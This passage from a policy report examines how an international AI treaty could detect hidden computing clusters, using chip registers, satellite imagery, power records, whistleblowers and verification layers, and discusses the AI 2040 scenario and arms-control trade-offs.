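They think investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

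The limit would hold only if every chip with a known owner were also in a known place. Epoch AI has catalogued large data centres and used permits, company documents and satellite images to confirm the details. These sites hold about 15 per cent of the world total, or 3 million chips. More than 12 million chips therefore have a known owner but no address in the catalogue. Most are probably in ordinary data centres, since Epoch AI was looking only for the largest ones. But if 5 per cent of the traced chips were somewhere other than where their owners said, that would add about 785,000 to the million, and 10 per cent would add almost 1.6 million.

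The name on the record may also be misleading, as it allegedly was in the Super Micro scheme. A company could also own its chips openly but secretly let its government use some of them.

In another respect the limit is too high, because it assumes all the missing chips are in one place. Many probably belong to small firms and universities that nobody has asked about their chips. The million is a fair measure of how many chips investigators still have to account for, but the largest hidden cluster could be bigger or much smaller.

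The unit is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten write of "chips", but their total is close to the 22 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for the whole world, so they may be counting H100-equivalents too. A treaty register would have to list physical chips, because each has its own serial number.

### What satellites, power records and people can find

How easy a data centre is to find depends mostly on its size. The times in this table come from the draft agreement and assume that the chips work at half speed:

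| H100e | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | under 3 hours | Very large site with major power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Unusually large cooling plant for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | Almost none; fits in a 12-metre container |

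Satellite images cannot show the chips inside a building, so analysts look for cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use common air-cooled units, and one with 100 needs little more than ordinary air conditioning.

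The best evidence for how small a data centre satellites can detect comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed every site below that. However, the test included only four smaller sites, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. A program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range, or slightly above it.

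Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of about 10,000 H100e rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources. They may also do worse, because Clymer tested his program on data centres that were already known, and a state building a secret one would try to conceal it.

As with chip orders, even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. If the program searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 innocent sites.

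Electricity records can narrow the search because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for an agency to check one by one. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock, and officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The search is harder at 0.1 megawatts, where there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much power. An outside government also needs the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, which a state hiding a site is unlikely to arrange.

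According to the draft agreement, people are a better source than satellites for finding small sites. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers and sales records as very useful for finding a rival's clusters at all four sizes, but satellites as only somewhat useful at 1,000 H100e and useless at 100. These ratings are their own judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful that whistleblowers would reveal small sites, because such sites employ fewer people who might talk.

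Employees could help expose a hidden data centre, especially one with many staff. If each employee had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the site in a given year, a project with 300 staff would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure that year, while one with 10 staff would have less than a 10 per cent chance. The true odds are unknown, and a government can choose loyal staff and threaten them. But insiders such as the owner of Junkers did expose parts of Germany's secret arms work.

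### Sixteen chips and ten thousand

The draft agreement would monitor clusters as small as about 16 H100e, but satellites can't reliably detect clusters smaller than roughly 10,000 H100e.

Scher and colleagues say clusters of 10,000 chips would probably be quite easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They set the treaty's threshold at 16 chips partly because finding smaller clusters would be even less feasible. The treaty text gives states 120 days to find every covered cluster, but the timetable in the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 chips.

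For small clusters, the proposals rely mainly on each country's own authorities, who can demand reports, read sales records and question the technicians who install the machines. This could work well against a company or a group of enthusiasts, but it would do little against a government hiding its own chips, because the investigators would answer to that government.

A rival that suspected this could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to an undeclared site. The draft requires approval from the council, which generally acts by consensus. If consensus were required here, either the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The UN inspectors in Iraq needed no such permission, but they were inspecting a country that had just lost a war.

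Other proposals face a smaller gap. Koopmanschap and Barten list two. The one by Miotti and colleagues would require licences for clusters above roughly 100 H100s and ban those above roughly 10,000. The one by Aguirre would set these thresholds at roughly 1,000 and 100,000. Satellites could help to enforce the bans, but not the licences.

The gap would also grow as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. On that trend, work that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but probably not one with 370. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods, though this research would be harder to police than chips.

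Inspectors who take the low threshold literally could have too many clusters to look for. The chips smuggled into China would fill about 41,000 clusters of 16 H100e, going by Epoch AI's middle estimate. Inspectors would do better to look first for the few places where many chips might be working together.

### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the options for supervising projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They think states could build six largely independent layers of checks:

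1. security features inside the chips that record what they do
2. devices that read the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

Inspectors can attach a sensor only to a machine they know about, so the first three layers mainly show whether a declared data centre is doing what its owner says. They can also help indirectly against hidden sites. If chips worked only with approved software, or if inspectors could prove where each chip had gone since it left the factory, a secret data centre would have trouble getting usable hardware. These measures would not affect the millions of chips already in use unless their owners replaced or modified them.

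The last three layers matter most for finding a site that already exists. They need little new technology and could start soon, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal those people are. Inspections, satellite images and public records provide weaker support. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

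The benefit of several layers of detection depends on how independent they are. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a project, and worked independently, the chance that all three would miss it would be 12.5 per cent. But a state that isolated its staff and watched them closely would weaken all three at once. If whatever defeated one always defeated the others, the chance of missing the project would stay at 50 per cent.

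IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help. It also wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre, so that engineers can test the technical layers of verification on real hardware before a treaty relies on them.

### A secret project in "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, tried to estimate what a hidden cluster could achieve. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries keep building data centres but slow the search for better methods. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

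In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's computing power goes into AI research, so the open projects have roughly 200 times as much as the secret one. The group argues that the secret project would fall behind because computing power drives progress. It might learn of new methods from published research or spies, but it could not copy hardware that way.

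This is based on the group's estimate that China, if it started a year before the deal and did the job well, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof. If the world total were 200 million H100e, China could divert 200,000 to 2.8 million. The middle estimate was 1.5 million, three times what the branch assumes, but it did not account for the chance that someone would discover the project.

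Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. They estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. But if the total is 200 million H100e, the other 1 per cent is 2 million, more than the secret project in the scenario would need. A state might also not declare all of its large data centres.

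The scenario and the draft treaty differ on what makes a hidden cluster dangerous. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with how the secret project compares with everyone else, while Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters too. At the speed they assume, 500,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 34 minutes. If some fixed amount of computing is enough to create a dangerous system, the rest of the world's 400-fold lead in chips hardly helps, but the ratio matters more if the danger is that one state overtakes another.

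One criticism of the plan, made by commenters on the AI Futures Project's launch post, is that a much more efficient method could let both governments run the system secretly on modest hardware. Defenders replied that the plan includes serious efforts to slow research into methods. That answers the objection only if those efforts succeed, and inspectors cannot monitor research by counting, as they can with chips.

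Another objection is that the new data centres would become a danger if the deal collapsed, because their owners could switch them to the forbidden research. Some critics would rather reduce the world's stock of chips. That would lessen this danger, but a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more because its rivals would have fewer.

If a count found fewer chips than expected, officials would also have to decide whether the cause was a clerical error or a secret project, perhaps under pressure from leaders who wanted the deal to survive. Japan's repeated denials in the Toshiba case show how slow governments can be to accept unwelcome evidence.

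### Could the register become a target list?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, gives a more basic reason to doubt that rivals would accept any of these proposals. They argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it helps one side attack the other. If the inspecting state needs to see more than the inspected state can safely reveal, no agreement is possible, even when both would like to spend less on arms. They find evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, in great-power rivalry before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

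Their argument applies to the draft agreement, which would give rivals the location of every significant cluster and concentrate the chips at fewer sites. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this because the sites would be easier to disable if a state broke the agreement, but a government that feared an attack would see it as a reason to refuse. Data centres are already targets in war, and Iran has struck Amazon's sites in the Emirates. Inspectors inside a building might also learn how to steal the models.

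The Soviet Union and the United States accepted something similar in 1991, when they exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms under the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Each could accept the risk partly because its missile submarines at sea would survive a first strike. A state cannot protect its data centres this way, and if it lost its few largest sites, it would lose most of its computing power.

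Declaring the largest sites, however, reveals little new information, because rivals can already find most of them from satellite images and news reports. The objection is stronger for small or secret military sites, where a declaration reveals the most and is hardest to check from outside. The draft therefore allows more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, although Scher and colleagues concede that other members might see special treatment as unfair.

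Better technology could also reduce how much a state has to reveal. Scher and Thiergart note that the time a chip takes to reply can show that it is in the right country without giving its exact address. Baker and colleagues describe equipment that would check what a data centre was doing without showing inspectors its models or data. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects research and government policy to lower the costs and security risks of verification, but warns that detailed rules for AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles.

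These methods protect secrets better than they protect data centres from attack. A general location may be enough to show that a chip has not left Malaysia, but an inspector who has to count the chips in a data centre needs its address. The AI 2040 plan therefore accepts that data centres will be vulnerable and tries to make both sides equally so, by putting each side's newest computers where the other could reach them, so that neither would gain much by leaving the deal. That could work between two states with similar amounts to lose, but a state with far fewer data centres, or weaker defences around them, would have good reason to keep some of its chips off the register.
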